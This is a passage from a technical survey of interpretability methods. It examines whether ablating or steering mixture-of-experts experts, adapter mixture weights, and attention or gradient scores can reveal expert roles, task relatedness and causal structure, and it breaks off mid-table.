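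Salomone and colleagues appear to have forbidden the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, which may have made specialists harder to find. Experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so such a group would combine experts that have no special connection with one another.

### Choosing an expert for comparison

Random groups match the number of experts removed but not the amount of text those experts handle, and removing any expert that handles a lot of text harms performance. The next table gives invented results for zeroing one expert at a time.

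| Expert removed (invented numbers) | Share of medical tokens it handles | Share of other tokens it handles | Rise in loss on medical text | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 121 | 40% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| A randomly chosen expert | 5% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expert 40, equally busy on medical text | 40% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Removing expert 121 raises the loss on medical text more than removing the randomly chosen expert does, but removing expert 40, which no one would call a medical expert, raises it just as much. In all three cases, the loss rises by 0.08 for every tenth of the tokens that the expert handled. So the model relies on expert 121 more for medical text than for other text, but only because it sends more medical text there. These results don't suggest that the expert does anything specifically medical. They would if removing it raised the loss on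 medical text more than removing another expert that handles as many medical tokens with similar weights.

The damage from removing an expert also depends on how engineers trained the model. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained small models on fresh text or on a smaller sample repeated 32 times. Repetition increased the typical damage from removing one expert by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout reduced the damage. This damage shows only that the model relies on the expert, though the paper treats it as a measure of specialisation. In these models, it also rose along with overfitting.

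### Forcing the model to use an expert

If an expert's name is right, using the expert more should have a predictable effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in the small models from their companion study, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*. Each expert in these models reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction, so the researchers could name it by the words its output makes more likely. They inspected the experts and judged that about 15% had a single clear theme, such as European capitals, and 65% mixed several.

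The router scores experts by the angle between their position and the token's, so Ternovtsii and Bilak could steer it by moving tokens' positions towards an expert for words about time. This raised the probability that the next word would be about time from 0.17 to 0.49. The median increase over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for", was 321%. For words about places it was 56%, and for social words such as "family" and "team" the effect was only 3%.

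These results show that an expert's output can still change the prediction after passing through the later layers. They are weaker evidence about what the expert does in ordinary text. The expert was named after the words it promotes, so we would expect it to promote those words when the model is forced to use it. Steering a token towards one expert also changes its angle to every other expert in the layer. Steering towards time and place together in one layer reduced the effect on time words from 567% to 41%, whereas steering towards experts in different layers hardly reduced it.

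Blocking an expert is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. On suitable prompts, blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking the place expert lowered that of place words by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words changed almost nothing because the router rarely chose them for those prompts, so an expert's ability to produce certain words evidently doesn't show that the model uses it to produce them.

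Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control. These models use at most 12 of 1,024 experts per layer for a token, so a random expert would be active for only about 1% of tokens on average. Rewriting the place expert's output vector gave more specific evidence, since it cut the probability of place words by 45.8% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

### Swapping in another route

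Removing experts reduces the amount of computation, which can do harm by itself. To avoid this, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, replaced a token's whole set of experts with another set of the same size. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets from the 32 experts with the highest router scores and recorded the probability of the solution's next token under each set.

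They then grouped tokens by how well the alternatives did on average. Tokens were *confident* if the average probability was above 90%, *ambiguous* between 50% and 90%, and *fragile* at 50% or below. These are the results for the last layer.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's own choice was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
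| Probability of the next token with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The router chooses well on confident tokens, but almost any choice works there, so a small change in the output reveals little about what the model relied on, as with attention swaps on confident predictions. On fragile tokens, where the choice matters, a better set of experts was usually available. The router's choice was among the ten best for 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30% by chance, and was the best less often than the 3% expected by chance. The gap on fragile tokens also appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, ranging from 12 to 25 percentage points.

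This gap overstates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers identified the best set by looking up the next token, which a router can't do. They acknowledge that the token may also have been a lucky guess. But at least part of the gap seems real. When they retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better on competition mathematics.

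Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. The prediction loss for a token depends only on the experts the router chose, so it doesn't measure whether an unused expert would have done better. Load balancing doesn't measure this either, because it responds to overall counts. The tokens an expert receives therefore don't show what it does best. For example, another expert might handle difficult medical tokens better but never receive them.

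Swapping experts can give opposite results depending on which other experts stay in place. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured how much of a token's hidden state each expert accounts for beyond what the higher-scoring experts already cover. They estimated this from the directions typical of each expert's tokens. For experts below the top choice, they made 39 comparisons in three models. The router's choice looked worse than the alternative in all 39 when they replaced the whole set of experts, but better in all 39 when they kept the higher-scoring experts and swapped only the one below them. The higher-scoring experts had already covered most of what a well-chosen expert could add. To test one expert's name, a researcher should therefore leave the token's other experts in place.

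### Compensation and unfamiliar states

Removing one expert at a time can miss its role if another part of the model compensates, just as leave-one-out misses redundant passages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 never changes the output, but setting both to 0 makes the output always 0. Forcing a unit to 1 when the input is 0 also changes the output, so combining removal with forcing can reveal a role that removal alone would miss. Removing experts in groups can also reveal such roles.

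Interventions can also damage a model's output for reasons unrelated to an expert's speciality. If a researcher forces the tokens of a poem through an expert for closing brackets, the later layers may receive hidden states unlike any in training, and the output may be nonsense whatever the expert's role. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) argues that muting experts in its two models avoids this problem because the models rescale the remaining weights, which keeps the layer's output in its natural range. Rescaling keeps the total weight at 1, but the model may never have used the remaining combination of experts in training.

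The same paper compares its chosen experts with random sets of equal size. Since disruption can also turn wrong answers into right ones, it subtracts these accidental gains from the answers lost. As a further precaution, researchers can use experts that the router nearly chose, as Yoon and colleagues did, and check that the layer's output stays within its range in ordinary runs.

All these interventions change only the model, so they can establish only claims about the model. If removing expert 121 stops a model from saying that a certain vitamin prevents heart disease, and removing another expert used equally often doesn't, then the model depends on expert 121 for that statement. This is true whether the model learned the statement from medical research or from advertisements.

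## Reading task relatedness from adapter mixtures

Adapters seem easier to interpret than experts because engineers choose the task each one learns. Suppose a model has frozen adapters for film reviews, translation and arithmetic. Engineers train only the mixture weights on a new task, classifying restaurant reviews, and the film-review adapter gets a weight of 0.8. A reader might infer from this weight that the two tasks are related or need the same skill. That is a data claim, since it is about the tasks and not only about this model.

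*AdapterFusion* (2020), an early method for mixing adapters, states the assumption behind this inference: an adapter gets a high weight if its information is useful for the new task. Building on the same idea, *Customizable Combination of Parameter-Efficient Modules for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) clusters tasks by their learned weights, and *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) treats each player of a game as a task and calls the player's weights a "style vector" of latent skills.

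### Rescaling an adapter

In a mixture of low-rank adapters, the weight $w_i$ multiplies adapter $i$'s update $B_i A_i x$, so multiplying $w_i$ by a constant and dividing $B_i$ by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. If engineers train the adapters and the weights together, the data cannot determine whether $w_i$ is 0.08, 0.8 or 8. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 doesn't help if they are the same for every input. For example, changing the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) gives the same output if $B_1$ becomes four times as large and $B_2$ a quarter as large. The requirement is more useful when a router computes new weights for each input, because after a fixed rescaling the weights would generally no longer sum to 1 on some inputs.

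Even without rescaling, adapters can differ in size, so an adapter with a large weight can make a small contribution, as with experts and attention. An adapter with a weight of 0.2 and an update of length 10 moves the output two and a half times as far as one with a weight of 0.8 and an update of length 1. If both updates were rescaled to length 1 without changing the output, the weights would be 2.0 and 0.8, or 71% and 29% of the total.

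Adapter norms do differ in practice. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 1,956 user-shared adapters for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The adapters chosen by one selection method had an average norm more than twice that of adapters picked at random.

*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) mixes an adapter for the main task with adapters that reduce bias. The task adapter's weight is close to 1, and those of the debiasing adapters are barely above 0. These weights are hard to interpret because an adapter's contribution also depends on the length of its update. The debiasing adapters may contribute almost nothing, or they may add long vectors with small weights. Measuring the lengths of their updates would help to distinguish these cases.

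### Adapters that can replace each other

*LoRAWeaver* (2026) points out that summing the weighted outputs of several low-rank adapters is the same as applying a single merged update. The weights therefore affect the output only through that update, and different weights can produce nearly the same update.

Suppose that on restaurant reviews, the film-review adapter typically adds the vector (1, 0) and a product-review adapter adds (1, 0.02). Weighting the film adapter 0.8 and the product adapter 0.2 gives (1, 0.004), and swapping the weights gives (1, 0.016). These results differ by about 1% of their length, so the training data barely favour either weighting, and the starting values or the order of the examples may decide which one is learned. Restaurant reviews would then look related to film reviews in one run and to product reviews in another. The data determine the total weight of 1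 much more precisely than its split between the two adapters.

This can happen even when no two adapters are nearly parallel. One adapter's update may be the average of two others, just as 2 is the average of 1 and 3 in the attention head example. A researcher can look for such cases by computing all the adapters' updates on a sample of inputs and checking whether any one adapter's updates nearly equal some combination of the others'.

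### What freezing and normalising solve

Freezing the adapters removes the rescaling problem, because training can no longer change $B_i$ to compensate for a change in $w_i$. The adapters' updates can still differ in size. To correct for this, a researcher can divide each update in each layer by its average length on the new task's inputs and multiply its weight by the same number. The rescaled weights then measure average contributions, so an adapter with a short update no longer looks more important than it is.

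Neither step determines how similar adapters split the mixing weight between them or shows whether later layers use what an adapter adds. Freezing can also be incomplete. *AdapterFusion* freezes its adapters but passes their outputs through a learned value matrix before mixing them. This matrix starts close to the identity, and a penalty limits its growth, but it can still lengthen some adapters' updates and shorten others'.

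*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) applies only one frozen adapter, at full strength. On two LLaMA models, this gave better average results than three methods that learn to blend adapters. Good performance therefore didn't require graded weights. However, choosing a single adapter can't show how closely a task is related to several others.

A method may also produce large weights regardless of how closely the tasks are related. *ReMix* (2026) reports that learned weights in existing adapter mixtures become extremely unequal, and therefore gives all selected adapters the same constant weight. If a method gives some adapter a weight of 0.8 on almost every task, a weight of 0.8 on a new task is weak evidence of a close relation.

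### Patterns in early adapter mixtures

*AdapterFusion* trained one adapter for BERT on each of 16 language tasks, then learned to mix all 16 for each task. Two adapters got high weights on many other tasks. One was trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the other on QQP, where it is to decide whether two questions mean the same. The mixtures for tasks with little data often relied on these two adapters, and mixing improved accuracy on several of those tasks, from 71.0% to 76.8% on RTE, a small dataset similar to MNLI, and from 85.2% to 90.3% on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. Earlier research had also found that training on MNLI first helps with other tasks.

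This outside evidence makes the interpretation plausible, but MNLI and QQP had the two largest training sets of the 16. Their adapters may be better trained, which would make them useful for many tasks without being closely related to any of them. The improvements also come from the whole mixture, so they don't show how much the MNLI adapter contributed.

*Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (2022) introduced Polytropon, which trains a small set of adapters, called skills, together with a table of which tasks use which skills. In a version with four skills, most tasks from the language benchmark GLUE were close together. The paper presents the table as a hierarchy in which complex tasks use the skills of simpler ones. But four skills allow only 16 combinations, and the model had 120 training tasks, so at least one combination had to be shared by eight or more tasks, however different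 they were.

The paper also tested Polytropon on eight levels of BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows instructions. It used the designers' list of the skills behind each level as a reference table. The agent mastered the levels in fewer episodes with the learned table than with the reference table. The paper concludes that tasks can help each other in ways that experts don't foresee. But the result also suggests that the learned skills differed from the ones used to build the levels, so a table that is good for training can be a poor description of what the tasks require.

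Polytropon averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately before multiplying them, so its weights are also not shares of the update. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first adapter's product $B_1A_1$ gets a weight of 0.64 and the second's gets 0.04. The remaining 0.32 goes to products that combine one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$.

Different layers can suggest different relations between the same tasks. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) trained a model with eight experts in each of 60 places on the GLUE tasks. One router mostly gave datasets their own experts but let MNLI, RTE and MRPC share, which makes sense because all three compare pairs of sentences. Another router in the same model sent most datasets to a single expert. A reader who saw only the first router would conclude that those three tasks are related, but the second would suggest that nearly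 all the tasks are alike. The model still scored 3.2% higher than one that averaged its experts without learned routing.

### Equal weights and untrained adapters

*Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022) tested whether Polytropon's success comes from recombining skills. It compared Polytropon with a finer-grained version in which different blocks of each adapter have their own mixing weights. Both versions were trained on many tasks and then adapted to new ones from a few examples. For the comparison, the researchers discarded the mixing weights after training and began adaptation from a plain average of the adapters. The table shows average accuracy on the new tasks.

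| Routing on the training tasks | Learned weights on the new task | Plain average on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Polytropon | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Finer-grained version | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Random | not tested | 66.0% |

A single shared adapter also reached 66.0%, so choosing skills for the new task added nothing. Learned routing therefore helped only on the training tasks, which the paper attributes to less interference between them. In such a model, a new task's routing weights are poor evidence of which skills the task needs.

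The plain average did well only because the researchers then retrained it on the new task. In a separate test without further training, the average of the finer-grained adapters reached 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for a single shared adapter. The mixing weights matter more when nothing else can adapt. When the researchers froze the adapters and trained only those weights, the finer-grained version still reached 68.3%.

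Liu and colleagues studied this case with 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to reuse the adapters on 62 tasks, learning the mixture weights from 100 examples per task. They also trained a new adapter on the same 100 examples and added it to some of the mixtures.

| Mixture | Without the task's own adapter | With the task's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 30 random public adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
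| Learned weights, 30 best-scoring public adapters | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Learned weights, 30 adapters filled with random numbers | not reported | 67.2% |

The unmodified model scored 46.7%, and the task's own adapter alone scored 65.7%. Learned weights were far better than equal ones, but this doesn't show that they found related tasks, because adding adapters filled with random numbers to the task's own adapter helped almost as much as adding real ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that mixing acts mainly as regularisation, meaning that it limits overfitting, although standard techniques such as dropout did not achieve the same gain. The method also learned several thousand weights, one for each adapter in each matrix of each layer, which may be enough to build a useful update out of unrelated parts.

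They then compared the weights of the 20 public adapters that scored highest on each task. The best of the 20 got about the same share as the others. When the task's own adapter was in the mixture, it got a much larger share than any of them. So the weights could be used to find an adapter trained on the same task, but not to tell which of the rest was most helpful. The comparison is limited because all 20 had already scored well and the shares don't account for the adapters' sizes.

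The adapter that performs best alone may not be the best one to mix. *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) describes PHATGOOSE, a router that chooses among 36 adapters for every token and layer. On one group of new tasks it scored 56.9%, against 45.4% for a plain average of all the adapters. On another group the average did slightly better (35.3% against 34.9%). The researchers also found the single best adapter for each dataset by trying them all. The router's performance had almost no relation to how closely its choices matched that adapter (the correlation between mismatch and performance was −0.2). On CB, a small dataset about whether one statement follows from another, PHATGOOSE almost never used the best adapter and still beat it by 10%.

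### Weights that follow the wording of a prompt

A router can also give an adapter a high weight because two datasets phrase their questions alike. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn tasks about images one after another and keep an adapter for each. One router that read only the text chose the right adapter more than 80% of the time on 17 of 24 tasks. Some datasets can be identified by phrases such as "Reference OCR token:". A new task with that phrase could get a high weight on the same adapter regardless of what the model had to do.

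The size of a weight can also depend on a setting, the constant by which these routers multiply their scores before the softmax. In one system, raising this constant from 28 to 80 increased the average weight on the correct adapter from 61% to 77%, although the adapters and their ranking stayed the same.

Yi and colleagues also forced the model to use the adapter that its router tends to confuse with the right one. Five of the six swaps made performance worse than the normal mixture, by as much as 45 points when the model used the adapter for one subset of the ImageNet photographs on another. The sixth, between two sets of questions about images, improved performance by 2.1 points. The router treated all six pairs as similar, but only one of the adapters was a good substitute.

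### Testing weights against measured transfer

The direct way to find out whether one task helps another is to measure it. Let $S_j(i)$ be the model's score on task $j$ with only the adapter for task $i$, and $S_j(0)$ its score with no adapter. The transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = S_j(i) - S_j(0).$$

A researcher would calculate this for every pair of tasks, then learn mixture weights for each target task without using its own adapter, and normalise the weights for length. If the weights reflect relatedness, adapters that transfer better to a target should also get higher weights for it. Including the target's own adapter would make the test too easy, since Liu and colleagues found that they could identify it well from the weights.

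The correlation between adapter weight and measured transfer should hold within each target, because some tasks leave more room for improvement than others. It should also hold after subtracting each adapter's average weight and average transfer over all targets. If the MNLI adapter gets a weight of 0.40 on a typical task and 0.42 on a particular one, the 0.42 reflects the adapter more than its relatedness to that task. The researcher needs several seeds for both the adapters and the weights. They can get a chance baseline by shuffling the adapter names and recomputing the correlation, which accounts for the dependence between pairs that share an adapter.

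A second measure is the drop in performance when the researcher removes one adapter from the mixture and relearns the other weights. This shows what the adapter adds to the others, which may be little even if it is the best single adapter. If two adapters are interchangeable, removing either one changes nothing, so the researcher should also remove groups. Liu and colleagues did something similar with adapters they had trained themselves on the 62 tasks. Mixing in the most helpful adapters from other tasks improved results, but the benefit fell to about that of random adapters as they excluded more of the helpful ones. The transfer therefore came from a few closely related tasks.

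Measured transfer also differs from relatedness because it has a direction, whereas two tasks are usually called related without specifying one. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) trains models on mixtures of task types, always with 6,000 examples in total, and estimates how much each type helps or harms a type left out of the mixture. A single symmetric score would hide the asymmetry in the paper's title.

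Transfer also depends on how engineers train the adapter. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), a small model without an adapter correctly answered 70.9% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science test. With adapters trained on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, its score ranged from 61.9% to 71.9%, depending on which parts of the adapter stayed fixed during training. Training on OpenBookQA could therefore appear to either help or harm performance on ARC-Easy.

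Tasks can even share all their steps with little transfer. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live. They then asked where a person's spouse lives, which requires exactly these two facts. Accuracy stayed below 10% without an adapter trained on the combined question, whether they averaged the adapters or used a router. Low transfer is therefore weak evidence that two tasks have nothing in common.

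No published study seems to have run the full test on adapters, with many pairs of tasks and several seeds. The closest is *Model ensemble instead of prompt fusion* (2022), which mixes the outputs of models that differ only in a trained prompt. For each of eight target tasks, it correlated the learned weights of the source models with their measured scores on that target. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.75 and averaged 0.36. Four were between 0.42 and 0.46, so in those cases the scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the weights. Setting the weights from the scores instead of learning them performed worse. A good mixture needs models whose errors offset each other, so a model that scores well but repeats the others' errors may warrant little weight.

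## When attention weights recover causal structure

Adapter weights are at best evidence of how tasks are related in the data. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that attention weights can show what causes what. Proofs of this exist for a few settings, but they need strong assumptions, because a model can predict very well while giving most of its weight to something that is not a cause.

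### A cause and its near copy

Suppose a power company predicts how much electricity air conditioners will use, $Y$, from the outdoor temperature, $X_1$, and the reading of a thermometer on a wall, $X_2$. The temperature drives demand, and the thermometer only follows the temperature. In standardised units,

$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + d,$$

where the noise $e$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the thermometer's error $d$ has one of 0.01. The company's model predicts $aX_1 + (1-a)X_2$.

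If the thermometer were perfect, every value of $a$ would give the same predictions. Because the thermometer has a small error, the mean squared error is $1 + 0.0001(1-a)^2$, which is 1 if the model uses only the temperature and 1.0001 if it uses only the thermometer. An attention layer that gives the temperature a weight of 0.2 and the thermometer 0.8 is therefore almost as accurate as one that uses only the temperature.

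If someone warms the thermometer with a hand, $X_2$ rises and the model predicts more demand, but actual demand stays the same. The weight of 0.8 supports the true model claim that the output depends on the thermometer, but the causal claim that the thermometer reading affects electricity demand is false.

The estimate of $a$ improves only slowly with more data, because the only information about $a$ comes from the tiny differences between the thermometer reading and the temperature. Estimating $a$ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million observations. If $X_2$ were an exact copy, no amount of data would be enough.

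### Causal graphs and their assumptions

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. The graph summarises a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that computes each variable from its parents and its own noise term. In the example, arrows run from temperature to demand and from temperature to the thermometer reading. Temperature is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, and it makes the thermometer reading and demand correlate although neither affects the other. If the company's records leave out the temperature, it is a hidden confounder.

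Causal discovery methods, which infer such graphs from data, usually make two assumptions. The first, the *causal Markov condition*, states that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything else except its effects. For example, if we already know the temperature, the thermometer reading doesn't help us predict demand.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. It fails when two effects cancel. For example, a thermostat runs the heating harder on colder days, so the indoor temperature hardly changes and looks unrelated to the weather, although the weather affects it. The assumption concerns a graph and a distribution, whether or not there is a model, so it is separate from the question of whether an explanation of a model is faithful.

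Even with both assumptions, several graphs often fit the data equally well. The graphs $X \to Z \to Y$, $X \leftarrow Z \leftarrow Y$ and $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ all imply that $X$ and $Y$ are correlated but are independent given $Z$. Knowing the order of events in time can identify the right graph, because an effect cannot precede its cause.

### How training can find a parent

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that training can make attention weights match a causal graph. The training data are sequences of letters in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier position. The graph is the same in every sequence, but the rule that turns a parent's letter into its child's letter changes from one sequence to the next. The model has to predict which letter the current rule would produce from the sequence's last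 letter. It can infer the rule only by comparing children with their parents, so it has to learn which position is the parent of which.

The model has two attention layers. After training, each position in the first layer attends to its parent and copies the parent's letter. The second layer finds the positions whose parent's letter matches the last letter of the sequence, and averages the letters at those positions. If the sequence ends in B, and earlier Bs had the children C, C and A, the model gives C a probability of two thirds.

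The proof follows the gradient of the first layer's attention scores. For position $i$, training initially favours the earlier position $j$ with the largest value of

$$g_{ij} = E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\right] - 1 .$$

Here $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a parent with letter $s$ has a child with letter $s'$, $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the overall frequency of $s'$, and the average is over all rules. The value is high if the letters at $j$ and $i$ are related in the way the current rule relates parents to children. For the true parent, it equals a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Nichani and colleagues show that the value is smaller for every other position, because a more distant ancestor carries less information about the child than the parent does. The parent's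 score therefore grows fastest, and the softmax gives the parent nearly all of the weight.

In a small example of the calculation, three positions form a chain, each the parent of the next, and each holds one of two letters. In half of the sequences, a child copies its parent's letter with probability 0.9, and in the other half it takes the other letter with probability 0.9. The table gives $g$ for each position that position 3 could attend to.

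| Candidate | Copying sequences | Switching sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Position 1 (the grandparent) | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Position 3 itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

The grandparent does badly in switching sequences because two switches restore the original letter. The variety of rules is essential because, if every sequence used the copying rule, position 3 itself would have the highest value, and attention would at first move there instead of to the parent. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that, averaged over the rules, every letter is equally likely to follow every other.

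Under its assumptions, the weight on the true parent ends up within $O(1/T)$ of 1, where $T$ is the sequence length. A position without a parent spreads its weight evenly over the positions it can attend to, since the weights must sum to 1. So even in this favourable setting, a positive weight does not always correspond to an arrow in the causal graph.

The theorem covers a simplified model with two trainable matrices, learned one after the other. Attention in the first layer depends only on position, so the parent has to be in the same place in every sequence. This isn't true of ordinary sentences, where a verb's subject can be two words back or ten. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained fuller two-layer transformers and found the same pattern. When each position had two or three parents, each head attended to a different parent, but they did not prove that this must happen.

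One obstacle to such a proof is that several heads may learn to attend to the same parent and miss the others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, call this *head collapse*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recover graphs with several parents per node, but only with a training objective designed to tie each head to a different parent-child relation. The parents must also influence the child in different ways. The proof does not apply to a model trained only to predict the next token.

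### Independence tests from one attention matrix

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) starts from a trained model and a single text, without assuming that the tokens are in causal order. It uses the last layer's attention matrix $A$ to estimate which tokens are correlated, and then which of those correlations disappear when other tokens are taken into account. It does not treat a large weight as a causal arrow.

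An attention head's output is $AV$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $V$ contains the value vectors. If the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the covariance of the outputs is $AA^\top$. Rohekar and colleagues convert this covariance to correlations and calculate partial correlations, which measure what remains between two tokens after accounting for others. They treat two tokens as conditionally independent when their partial correlation is near zero, and give these independences to a standard causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm returns a class of graphs that fit the independences and can indicate hidden confounders.

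Suppose the attention matrix for three tokens is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$AA^\top$ implies a correlation of 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.41 between tokens 1 and 3. Because 0.71 × 0.58 = 0.41, token 2 fully accounts for the correlation between the other two. The method therefore links token 2 to each of the others but does not link token 1 to token 3. Token 3's raw attention weights are 0.25 on both token 1 and token 2, which alone would suggest that both are equally direct causes of it, but the weight on token 1 reflects an indirect effect. The method rules out that tokens 1 and 3 both cause token 2, but it does not otherwise determine the direction of influence.

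Rohekar and colleagues state that the true graph belongs to the class their method finds if a structural causal model generated each text and each output vector in the last layer identifies its own token. The causal Markov condition and faithfulness must also hold.

The assumption about value vectors is especially doubtful, because similar words tend to have similar value vectors. If those of tokens 1 and 3 had a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation between their outputs would be 0.38, but the method would calculate zero and miss the link. An ordinary independence test also uses many observations of the same variables, but this method has only one text, so it treats the many entries of the value vectors as its observations.

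To explain BERT's classifications of 60-token IMDb reviews, they used the graphs to look for a small set of words that would change the classification if hidden. Their method needed 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 for a search guided by raw attention. This is good evidence that the graphs help find what BERT relies on, but it doesn't test whether the graphs match the causes behind the text.

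The discovery algorithm can also introduce errors. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) describes a transformer that runs one such algorithm exactly and that reproduced the algorithm's wrong graphs along with its right ones.

### Sensitivity to past inputs

For measurements over time, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, leave the weights aside and ask how the prediction responds to each past value. Let $p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})$ be the true distribution of variable $i$ at time $t$ given the past. They prove that variable $j$ directly affects $i$ after a delay of $\ell$ steps exactly when

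$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})\right)^2\right] > 0 .$$

We change one past value slightly, keep all the others fixed, and see whether the distribution of the outcome changes. The causal Markov condition implies that it can't change if the value isn't a direct cause, and faithfulness implies that it must change somewhere if the value is one. In the electricity demand example, changing the thermometer reading doesn't affect the distribution once the temperature is fixed, so the reading's score is zero.

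The main conditions rule out cases like these:

| Condition | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Causes act with a delay of at least one time step | The records are daily, but heat raises demand within the hour |
| The model sees far enough back | An effect takes ten days, and the model sees five |
| Hidden influences do not connect the outcome with variables that do not cause it | The records include the thermometer but not the temperature |
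| Effects do not cancel (faithfulness) | A thermostat offsets the weather |
| Past values can vary separately | One variable is an exact copy of another |

The last condition excludes the exact copy but allows the near copy. The theorem is about the true distribution, which a trained model only approximates. If the power company's model has $a = 0.2$, its prediction responds four times as strongly to the thermometer as to the temperature. Gradients would then point to the wrong variable, as the attention weights do. The gradients describe the model correctly, but the model differs from the ideal predictor.

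The paper's title overstates the role of transformers. Nothing in the theorem is specific to them, and in the simulations a simple convolutional network performed about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. On CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic air-quality, traffic and medical data, a plain feed-forward network did better than a small transformer on air quality (AUROC 0.91 against 0.87) and medicine (0.87 against 0.72), but worse on traffic (0.63 against 0.70). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 as chance.

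Hidden causes led to errors in practice too, with the transformer inferring more false links as Wang, Wang and Huang hid more variables. The results were considerably more accurate when they used the transformer's graph as the starting point for an algorithm that allows for hidden causes.

### Why gradients and raw attention disagree

Wang, Wang and Huang also tried to read the graph directly from attention weights. The weights revealed little about the graph in four-layer transformers, but in one-layer transformers they were much more accurate and agreed better with the gradient-based scores.

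As in the text classifiers of 2019, the likely reason is that hidden states mix information from several positions. Two layers are enough to show the effect. Suppose $x_1$ causes the outcome and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The first layer copies the value of $x_1$ into the position of $x_2$, replacing what was there, and the second layer gives that position a weight of 0.9. Someone who looks at the second layer would conclude that $x_2$ matters most, because an attention weight describes only one layer. But changing $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so its gradient, which is computed through every layer, is zero, and gradient attribution assigns all the importance to $x_1$.

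Reading a graph from gradients also involves choices. Wang, Wang and Huang used relevance propagation, averaged the absolute scores over many inputs and kept the $k$ highest-scoring candidate causes for each variable. This rule assigns $k$ causes to every variable, even one that has none. In their simulations, variables had three causes on average, and on linear data the accuracy changed noticeably when $k$ was far from three.

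### Attention in systems with known causes

Simulated systems provide a direct test, because the researcher knows the causes. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked which variables influenced an outcome at a particular moment. When a robot pushes a block, for instance, an obstacle affects the block only if it is in the block's path.

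They trained an attention model to predict the outcome and encouraged each head to focus on one input. They counted a variable as a cause if its average attention exceeded a threshold, which they chose to maximize accuracy. They did the same with gradients. Their own method learns to predict the outcome from as few variables as possible at each moment. The table shows how often each method was wrong.

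| System | Attention | Gradients | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible cause | 48% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
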